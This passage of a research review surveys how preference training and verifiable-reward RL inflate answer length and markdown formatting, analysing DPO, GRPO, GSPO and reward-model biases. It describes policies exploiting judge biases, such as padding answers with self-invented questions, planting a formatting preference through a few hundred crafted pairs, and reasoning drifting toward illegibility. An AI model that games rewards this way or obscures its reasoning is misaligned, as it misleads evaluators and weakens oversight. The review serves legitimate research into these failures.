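The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled rate as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%, which is 12 points below the raw rate. The text probably reports that gap by mistake.

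Without the penalty, both AlpacaEval rates rose between the first and third rounds. But the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, fell over the same rounds, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ended below that of the starting model. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in the long answers. The length-controlled rate seems to have overstated this model's quality, perhaps because so many of its answers were far longer than the baseline's.

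More passes over the first round's preference pairs did not significantly raise the win rate. The later improvement on AlpacaEval and the later growth in length seem to have come from training on new answers from the latest policy.

### Why a small preference becomes a large one

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied a single round of DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward for any answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences over dialogue replies and over summaries. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. But the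 trained policy wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the reward becomes biased toward length outside its training data, and that the policy exploits this bias.

Part of that correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens, and the tokens a policy samples are on average more probable under that policy than under the reference model. A longer answer therefore tends to have a larger sum even if training taught the policy nothing about length. The 30–46% figure alone is not enough to establish that a learned preference for length caused the growth.

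On the dialogue data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass, and the win rate peaked at the same point. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising.

In iterative training, the judge labels the new, longer answers before the next round, so the training data then includes them. An unbiased judge could then correct the policy's drift toward length. Length would probably keep growing over many rounds only if the judge kept preferring the longer answers.

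The second proposed cause explains why even a weak preference of this kind might matter. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, trained Mistral 7B for one round on pairs ranked by the same reward model, PairRM. The trained policy's answers averaged 1,623 characters when the training answers came from other models and 2,198 when the policy had written them itself. The length-controlled win rate was also higher in the second case, at 23.7% compared with 20.8%, so training on the policy's own answers made its output better as well as longer.

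Those answers were also much more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the chosen and rejected answers averaged 0.86 when the policy had written both and 0.64 when they came from other models. Shen and colleagues suggest that the reward model can't rank such similar answers accurately, and that training the policy to tell them apart produces overly large updates and wordy answers. They didn't measure how often the reward model ranked the pairs incorrectly.

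If two answers are almost equally good, a small bonus for length can decide which one wins, and DPO treats that win like any other. Pairs that are hard to rank may therefore amplify the judge's bias toward length, though random ranking mistakes wouldn't favor length by themselves.

The choice of judge can affect how long a policy's answers are, even when the judges label the same pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of labeling pairs for DPO. One used GPT-4o as the judge, and the other always preferred the answer from the larger model. The policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer.

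### What held length down, and what it cost

Park and colleagues subtracted α from the reward for every token in an answer in the training objective. In the DPO loss derived from this objective, α times the difference in length, |c| − |r|, is added inside σ. The policy then learns less from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and more from pairs in which it is shorter. At the start of a round, every pair has a weight of 0.5 in ordinary DPO. With α = 0.02, the weight is 0.27 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

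On the dialogue data, the penalty made the final answers almost half as long as those from ordinary DPO. The win rate improved steadily over two passes instead of peaking early. On summaries, the win rate fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues used the same penalty in their later rounds. The average answer was 2,058 characters after the first round, 1,938 after the second and 2,045 after the third, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. But accuracy on grade-school math fell from 73.7% to 66.4% in the second round and 65.8% in the third, compared with 72.0% for the starting model. The penalty may not have caused the drop, because the second round was also the first to use the policy's own answers, and Liu and colleagues report no math score for the unpenalized run.

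In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), iterative DPO made the model's answers much longer than those of the SFT model. Adding a length penalty to the reward shortened them and raised the length-controlled win rate, but the penalized model did worse on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. Some of those prompts may need longer answers, or the benchmark's judge may favor them.

Shen and colleagues' method, AIPO, changes the DPO loss without adding a term for length. Ordinary DPO takes the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and compares this margin under the policy with the margin under the reference model. AIPO multiplies the reference model's margin by 1 + α, which gives more weight to pairs where the reference model already agreed with the judge and less to pairs where it didn't. Long answers have lower probabilities on average, so when the two agree,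 the chosen answer is often the shorter one, and the change acts partly as a length penalty. AIPO also includes a term that keeps the probabilities of chosen answers from falling.

AIPO's final answers averaged 1,977 characters with Llama 3 8B and 2,423 with Mistral 7B. SPPO, another iterative method, averaged 2,066 and 2,163, so AIPO's answers were shorter with Llama but longer with Mistral. With Mistral 7B, AIPO's raw win rate was 37.8% and its length-controlled rate only 29.6%, which suggests that length still helped. In the researchers' tests with ordinary DPO, stronger starting models generally lengthened their answers less. SimPO lengthened answers the most, even though it divides each answer's log-probability by its length to discourage padding.

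*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) kept the loss unchanged but changed how it selected preference pairs. The policy, which started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded them itself. The chosen answer was the shortest in a top band of scores, rather than the highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer was the longest in a bottom band. The parameter ρ sets the width of both bands. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the chosen answer is the shortest that scored at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest that scored at most 3.8.

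Average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters for four rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The method also trained the policy to grade better, by having it compare its own judgments. In runs without this extra training, the researchers varied ρ in the fourth round:

| ρ in the fourth round | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
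|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Shorter answers lowered the raw win rate by about four points, but the length-controlled rate hardly changed. Without length control, answers grew by only about 100 characters from the previous round's 1,967. That is much less than the "length explosion" the paper warns about, but it was a single round, and the earlier rounds had all controlled length. The starting model had also already gone through preference training and wrote about 1,900 characters per answer.

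Two rounds of training raised the judge's average grade for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to tell good answers apart. The ideal formula assumes a fixed score, so it describes these runs only loosely.

### Growth that slows, stops or reverses

Growth in length from round to round can fade even without length control. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the original self-rewarding method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. It compared the method with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its own top-rated answers, and with SPIN, which always treats answers from a dataset as chosen and the policy's answers as rejected. The table gives average length in characters, with the length-controlled win rate in brackets.

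| Round | Self-rewarding | Rejection sampling | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,324 (8.7%) | 1,324 (8.7%) | 1,324 (8.7%) |
| 1 | 1,567 (13.3%) | 1,385 (9.0%) | 1,712 (5.6%) |
| 2 | 1,789 (17.0%) | 1,406 (9.6%) | 1,150 (7.1%) |
| 3 | 1,865 (17.5%) | 1,451 (8.8%) | 1,705 (5.0%) |
| 4 | 1,882 (19.9%) | 1,487 (6.6%) | 1,404 (8.9%) |

Self-rewarding lengthened answers by 243 characters in the first round and by only 17 in the fourth. Over the same run, the chosen and rejected answers became more alike, and the difference between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. Wang and colleagues prove that DPO's updates weaken as the model's internal representations of the two answers become more similar. Shen and colleagues, however, suggest that similar answers produce updates that are too large. The slowing growth fits the proof better, but similar pairs could still lengthen answers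 in early rounds.

To keep the two answers in each pair distinct, Wang and colleagues took rejected answers from the original model when those scored lower, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained model when those scored higher. This strengthened the training signal and restored growth in both win rate and length. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen to 27.9% and the average answer length to 2,063 characters.

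With rejection sampling, length kept increasing after the win rate had begun to fall. SPIN's lengths went up and down instead of compounding, possibly because its chosen answers come from a dataset and don't get longer as the policy's do. Once the policy's answers are longer than the dataset's, DPO tends to shorten them. These repeated corrections did little to improve quality.

The results were less reassuring when a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, did the grading. The raw win rate of self-rewarding rose slightly in the last round, from 28.1% to 28.9%, while the controlled rate fell from 21.4% to 19.6%. The two rates diverged more under the modified method, with the raw rate rising from 31.3% to 35.4% between its two rounds and the controlled rate falling from 26.6% to 19.9%. The modified method's Arena-Hard score rose in the same round, so the benchmarks give conflicting evidence about whether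 quality fell.

Starting each round from the original model can also limit compounding. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated rounds that also retrained the reward model, and found this restart the most robust option, although it limited how far the policy could improve. In the ideal formula, restarting with the original model as the reference removes the factor T, so any remaining bias comes from the current judge rather than from all the earlier rounds.

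Rounds have also become shorter. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested versions of DPO that update the model writing the answers at different intervals. Occasional updates worked nearly as well as constant ones, and both beat training on a fixed set of answers. With constant updates, each round is a single training step, so length can be plotted by step, as in PPO or GRPO.

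Iterative preference optimization does not inherently favor long answers. *SAFER* (2025) uses iterative DPO to control how long a model reasons about safety before it answers. The theoretical paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward as the log-probability of the model's own answer. Since longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, that reward would tend to favor short ones. We can therefore conclude little from its guarantees about runs in which the model writes out a grade.

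Length can also fall under an ordinary reward model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, whose answers initially averaged 3,147 characters, against a Skywork reward model. After 150 steps of GRPO, the average had fallen to 1,756 characters and the length-controlled win rate had risen from 59.4% to 77.1%. The paper's own algorithm, DPPO, reached 80.9% with 2,003 characters. Shorter answers didn't prevent later checkpoints from doing worse on AlpacaEval while earning more reward.

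But the older pattern hasn't disappeared. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, reports that DPO raised the average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The paper calls this nearly a doubling, though it is an increase of about half. Switching to GRPO with only the reward model's score worsened the problem, because the model learned to pad its answers by generating further questions and answering them. The developers then strengthened the KL penalty and scaled the reward according to how much each answer's length differed from that of a larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt.

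*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplied the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a length penalty. In its comparison of the two methods, subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength tested, while multiplying let the task reward keep improving. A likely reason is that with a subtracted penalty, even a worthless answer can score higher by being short, whereas with a length factor, an answer with zero task reward still gets zero.

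## Length growth and collapse where a rule checks the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a rule, as in mathematics and logic. In the simplest case, the rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the length, but length can still change a great deal. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The average answer grew almost linearly from 500 tokens to 2,000 over 1,000 steps. The run had no judge, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain this growth.

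Some of this growth may be useful. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and a policy that works through more cases may be right more often. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO pushes toward longer answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones, which is the covariance rule with correctness as the score. It concludes that a policy can't exploit length under GRPO. However, the derivation seems to give every token the full weight of its answer's score, which standard GRPO does not do.

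### What dividing by length does

In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward relative to its group. The standard loss applies that advantage to every token in the answer, then divides by the number of tokens. For example, a group might have two correct answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

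| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

The update penalizes each token of the long wrong answer a quarter as much as each token of the short wrong answer. The same update would result without division by length if the four answers had earned four different rewards, although the rule gave only two. The short correct answer gains probability faster than the long correct answer, and the short wrong answer loses probability faster than the long wrong answer. Correct answers therefore become shorter on average, and wrong answers become longer. Without the division, neither average length would change in this example.

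If each answer's log-probability changes in proportion to its weight, the average over all four answers stays the same at first, because the two effects cancel. So the division alone doesn't explain why a policy's overall average rises or falls.

### Growth among wrong answers

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Over 300 steps of GRPO, test accuracy rose from almost zero to 71%. Correct answers stayed about the same length or grew slightly, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. Samineni and colleagues argue that the growth is a side effect of how GRPO spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. DeepSeek, by contrast, had attributed longer answers in its R1 model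 to learned habits such as reflection and backtracking.

They also trained a version of the model with supervised updates on only its own correct answers. Its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones, which suggests that training on wrong answers contributed to the growth. But they didn't run GRPO without the division, so the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

The set of wrong answers also changed as the policy improved. Suppose wrong answers average 200 tokens on easy problems and 400 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Once the policy solves all the easy problems, the average wrong answer rises from 300 tokens to 400, even if answers to hard problems stay the same length. The version trained only on correct answers reached just 54% accuracy, so more of its mistakes may have been on easy problems. Comparing lengths on the same problems throughout training would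 reduce this effect.

### Opposite trends under the same reward

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's division by length but changes the clipping. GRPO clips each token separately, excluding it from the update once its probability has moved too far since sampling. GSPO clips whole answers, which excludes many more tokens. In the usual configuration, the limit is tighter for wrong answers than for correct ones, so more wrong answers are excluded. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the shorter ones.

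Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, compared the GRPO and GSPO losses on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. They trained it on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and tables, and changed only the loss between runs. Answer length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. The reward included credit for correct formatting and a small penalty near the length limit, but it was the same in both runs, so it can't by itself explain the opposite trends.

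Under GSPO, length collapsed when training used ViRL39K alone but grew when the researchers added DAPO-Math-17K, a set of mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning these problems require. The growth would fit the covariance rule if longer answers to these problems were more often correct, but the researchers don't report the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.

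Their own objective, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. In the example above, every token would again have a weight of +1 or −1. LUSPO prevented the collapse on ViRL39K and also produced longer answers in text-only mathematics. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy was also higher with LUSPO. The smaller model scored 41.3% across four benchmarks, compared with 37.3% with GSPO, and the larger model scored 80.0% across two, compared with 68.0%.

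Liu and colleagues say the longer answers give the model more room to reason, but their results on image questions make this less certain. GSPO averaged 43.6% across six benchmarks after a training run in which its answers collapsed in length, and the same after a run on mixed data in which they grew. LUSPO, the new loss, averaged 45.6% and 45.9% with the same two training sets. Its advantage was about two points whether or not answer length collapsed under GSPO.

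Xie and colleagues compared two runs that used the same base model and algorithm. In one, answers became slightly shorter while reward and validation accuracy improved. In the other, answers kept getting longer and neither measure improved. The runs also differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison can't identify what made answers grow. But it does show that longer answers are neither necessary for improvement nor evidence of it, which is another reason not to equate length with reasoning.

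Even a rule-based reward may favor some extra text through its format requirements. In *GeometryZero*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on geometry problems. With 7-billion-parameter models, answers grew quickly in the first few steps, then shortened, and later grew again. The researchers suggest that the format reward first taught the models to write out their reasoning, that the accuracy reward then removed redundant text, and that more complex reasoning developed last. They didn't test this hypothesis by removing the format reward. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, GRPO produced no second rise.

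### Adding a judge to the same algorithm

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 40,000 questions about audio clips, using GRPO throughout but varying the reward. When the reward covered only the final answer and the format, the model's written reasoning shrank almost to nothing.

They then added a rubric reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote criteria for each question, judged which ones the policy's reasoning met, and updated them as the policy improved. Reasoning length grew sharply under this reward, probably because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. A length penalty kept the length stable. The table gives accuracy on three audio benchmarks.

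| Reward | Length of reasoning | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Correct answer and format | Fell to near zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Rubric added, no length penalty | Exploded | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Rubric and length penalty | Stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Adding the judge reversed the trend, which is much better evidence of judge-driven growth than a single rising curve. Accuracy also rose, so some of the added reasoning was useful. But the penalized policy did slightly better with less text, and the policy that wrote almost no reasoning still scored ten points above the starting model on MMAU.

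### Changes in style that nothing rewards

A reward for the final answer also leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. Xie and colleagues counted words over the first 1,800 steps of training and found that "check" and "verify" gradually became more common. Chinese words also began to appear, although all the training puzzles were in English. Answers containing certain foreign-language words generally scored lower, so under a simple reading of the covariance rule, such words should become rarer. But a comparison across prompts can mislead, as it can for length, because the words may have appeared more often on hard puzzles, where scores were low anyway.

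Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the policy's output. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because the policy has to imitate a fixed body of text. They prove that when only the final answer is rewarded, drift can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. The theorem shows only that such drift is possible, and a particular run may drift very little.

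They also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a policy can reach, which they take as a sign that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. However, their definition of drift includes the final answer as well as the reasoning, and they acknowledge that changes in the answers alone could explain the result. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a policy has to write less readable reasoning to become more accurate.

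Their experiments used three small base models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they showed other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the trained model's final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

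Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a policy has to discover new behavior. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas Llama and Gemma started with accuracy below 10%. This explanation fits the results but rests on three models and one dataset. The comparison also doesn't measure how far legibility fell from the starting model, because the other group learned to imitate worked solutions during supervised fine-tuning.

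Llama and Gemma models trained from different seeds also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Each run seems to have produced its own reasoning patterns. A judge with a consistent preference would be more likely to push repeated runs toward the same patterns.

### Checks that separate the causes

Measuring the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately is a simple first check on why answers grew. A judge that rewards length regardless of quality should lengthen both, whereas GRPO's division by response length favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. The gap between them has to be compared with its size before training. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 GSM8K problems averaged 281 tokens before GRPO, and correct ones averaged 212. After 100 steps, the averages were 295 and 212. The gap widened,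 as expected from GRPO's division, but with so few problems the small increase could be due to chance.

A more direct test changes the normalization but keeps the reward, data and starting model fixed. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives tokens in long and short answers the same weight. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several training methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that GRPO's per-answer average was one of two methods that left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the spread of rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this reduces the bias but makes the gradients noisier. If the trend persists under a length-neutral loss, the data or the reward becomes a more likely cause. Replacing the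 reward while keeping the loss fixed, as in the audio experiments, can then help separate those two.

Each comparison also needs several seeds. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the same GRPO setup produced MiniCPM models whose answers averaged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, depending on the data seed. Two single runs with the same reward and loss could therefore differ threefold in answer length.

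## Bold text, lists and emoji under a reward that prefers them

Chat models usually format their answers in markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and list items with hyphens or numbers. Adding or removing this markup can leave every word unchanged, so a judge's preference for formatting is easier to isolate than its preference for length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured this preference in several judges, introduced a known amount of it into a reward model, and trained policies against that model.

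### Which formats judges prefer

The researchers collected seven open models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each pattern, such as bold text, they kept the answers that contained it and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. Each judge then compared 200 pairs per pattern. A tie counts as half a win in the table below, so a judge with no preference should score about 50%.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
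|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and rated the other 19% as ties. Its figure for lists is less certain because the wins and ties in the paper's appendix add up to only 71%.

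All five judges favored bold text, but their preferences for emoji varied widely. The same policy could therefore learn to use more emoji when trained with one judge and fewer when trained with another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases. The retraining weakened the preference for bold text and strengthened the preference for lists, which was not one of the biases it targeted.

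No human raters saw these edited pairs. The evidence about people comes from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold text. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text and lists but not its preference for emoji and links. The conclusion about emoji and links rests on very small numbers. Emoji appeared in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, or roughly 364 and 309 answers. These figures are about as consistent with a weak preference for emoji as with no preference.

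The votes also don't separate the effect of formatting from that of other differences between the answers. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and longer answers have more room for lists. The same problem affects the comparisons GPT-4 judged on AlpacaEval, where 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones had bold text. One of the two answers in every AlpacaEval comparison comes from GPT-4, so part of that gap may reflect how GPT-4 formats its answers and how often it wins.

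A preference for formatting isn't necessarily a bias. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so people who vote for it may be voting for a better answer. But Zhang and colleagues show cases in which GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then above it once the researchers had formatted it. In one case, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow as about 148.5 meters, and adding bold text was enough to change the winner. The paper gives only two such examples and doesn't estimate how common they are.

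### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

To control the strength of the preference, the researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and removed every pair in which either answer had bold text or a list. They added a small number of edited pairs to the remaining 71,600, always labeling the formatted version as preferred, and trained a reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher in the 200 test pairs.

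| Share of planted pairs added | Approximate number | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not given | 79.5% |

The columns for bold and lists come from separate reward models. About 100 pairs produced most of the preference for lists, while the preference for bold rose sharply only between 250 and 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to seven points, so the smaller changes may be noise.

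Planted pairs may have such a large effect because their two answers differ only in formatting, which makes the preference easy to learn. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and the label doesn't indicate which difference mattered. However, the test pairs were made with the same editing procedure, so the test may overstate how much the planted preference affects ordinary answers.

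The resulting preference wasn't unusually strong. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback and added nothing, the reward model preferred bold in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Yet in a standard version of that dataset, bold text appears in 3.2% of the preferred answers and 2.6% of the rejected ones. As with length, the reward model seems to have turned a slight skew in the labels into a strong preference.

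These percentages show how often formatting raised the score, not by how much, so two reward models that both prefer bold in 88% of pairs could differ greatly in how strongly they push a policy toward using it.

### Growth over three rounds

For the main training runs, the researchers gave one reward model both preferences. It then preferred the answer with bold text in 83% of test pairs and the answer with a list in 80%. The policy was an SFT version of Llama 3 8B that used bold text in 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. It was trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, each using about 20,000 prompts and the best and worst of five answers to each prompt.

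Two other runs started from the same SFT model. One used PPO, and the other was a single pass of DPO over all 60,000 prompts, using only answers from the SFT model. The table also includes two public models that other groups trained from the same SFT model against reward models with no planted preference.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school math |
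|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Single-pass DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Public iterative DPO model, nothing planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Public PPO model, nothing planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Zhang and colleagues plot the shares after every round but give exact values only for the start and the end. They report that the first round, which used a third of the prompts, produced about as much formatting as the single pass over all the prompts, so after round one the shares were roughly 4% for bold text and 45% for lists.

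Measured in log-odds, the growth of bold text slowed by more than half per round, from a rise of about 2.5 in the first round to about 2.1 over the next two combined. In percentage points, it gained about 4 in the first round and 23 over the next two, because bold text was so rare at the start that even a large rise in log-odds added few points. Lists were already common, and their share rose most in the first round on both scales.

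Tripling the number of prompts in a single pass added little, but running new rounds added a lot. One reason is that the reference model changes every round, so the preference can compound, as it can for length.

If each of five answers to a prompt has a 0.37% chance of containing bold text, at least one will contain it for 1.8% of prompts, or about 370 of the first 20,000. If the chance is 4.2%, at least one will contain it for 19% of prompts, or about 3,900. The reward model could therefore have about ten times as many chances in the second round to favor a bold answer over a plain one. This calculation assumes that the five answers are independent, which is too simple, since some prompts are more likely than others to produce bold text.

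PPO, which also generates fresh answers throughout training, raised bold text far above the single-pass level, but the share of lists only two points above it.

The two public models used bold text or lists heavily without a planted preference. The one from *RLHF Workflow*, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text more often than any of the planted runs. The one trained with PPO used little bold text but the most lists. Their reward models were trained on more preference data, and the training algorithms differed too, so the table can't show which of these caused the contrast.

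Removing formatted examples from the reward model's training data did not prevent growth either. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used a lot of formatting, with single-pass DPO under four reward models, including the cleaned model with nothing planted. Bold text and lists became more common in all four runs. The cleaned model still had a slight preference for bold, but its 51% score for lists was indistinguishable from no preference. Lists may have become more common because they correlated with something else it rewarded, such as thoroughness or length.

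The policy's answers probably improved in some respects as well. Over three rounds of DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 20.7%, then 28.3%, then 33.1%. Bold text can't explain much of the first increase, because only about 4% of answers had any. Lists could have contributed more. The later gains are harder to interpret because the win rate comes from a GPT-4 judge and corrects for length but not for formatting. Accuracy on grade-school math rose by 3.6 points with DPO, while scores on harder math and on coding changed by less than a point. With PPO, grade-school math accuracy fell by 3.3 points. These tests don't measure whether the new bold text and lists helped readers.

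### Why formatting grows differently from length

Every answer has a length, so a reward model can compare longer and shorter answers from the first training step. Formatting is either present or absent, so when a policy rarely uses it, there are few chances at first to compare answers with and without it.

Formatting is also easy to add. The policy can bold a phrase by putting two asterisks on either side of it, without needing any new facts. Lengthening a response is riskier because the added text may contain mistakes or repetition that lower the score.

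A fairly small reward bonus can outweigh the KL penalty on formatting. If a policy starts using a feature in every answer and changes nothing else, the KL divergence rises by ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the share of the SFT model's answers that already had the feature. That is about 5.6 for bold text, which the SFT model almost never used, and about 1.3 for lists. With β at 0.1, the penalty per answer is only 0.56 reward points for bold text and 0.13 for lists, so any larger bonus makes the change worthwhile. Length has no comparable maximum, since each additional sentence can add to the divergence.

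Some finished models already format nearly all their answers. In Zhang and colleagues' count on AlpacaEval prompts, Google's Gemma 2 9B used bold text in 87% of its answers, and two versions with further preference training used it in 91% and 96%. That share can hardly rise further, but the number of bold phrases in each answer can. Researchers therefore need to count phrases as well as answers, because the use of bold text may keep growing after the share levels off.

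The mix of prompts can limit how common a feature becomes. Suppose a policy almost always writes a list for 27% of prompts, such as requests for steps or examples, and does so only 0.1% of the time for the rest. A bonus worth 2.5 in log-odds would raise that 0.1% to 1.2%, leaving the overall share near 28%. Bold text suits almost any prompt, which may help explain why bold gained 4.6 in log-odds over the three rounds and lists only 1.2, although the reward model preferred them at similar rates. Another possible explanation is that bold earned a larger bonus. The researchers had found that bold dominated when they planted both preferences in equal amounts, so they used twice as many list pairs.

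Selection without training produced much less formatting than training did. When the reward model with both planted preferences picked the best of 256 answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection can't produce a formatted answer to a prompt if none of the sampled answers has formatting, but training on other prompts can make the model more likely to format its answer to that one.

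### Removing the preference from the reward model

The simplest remedy is to delete every training pair that contains formatting. For Zhang and colleagues, this meant discarding 57% of the pairs in the revised study's base dataset. The resulting reward model was almost neutral, preferring bold in 49% of test pairs and lists in 52.5%. But its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better of two answers, fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on chat and from 85.1% to 81.4% on reasoning. The researchers had first removed the test pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the drop wasn't only because the model had stopped favoring formatted answers.

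They also trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels. An additional loss pushes the quality score's correlation with the amount of formatting toward zero and makes the formatting score correlate with it as strongly as possible:

loss = |corr(quality score, amount of formatting)| − corr(formatting score, amount of formatting)

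After training, developers would keep the quality score and discard the formatting score. The paper says at one point that the evaluation used the formatting score, but this looks like a notation error.

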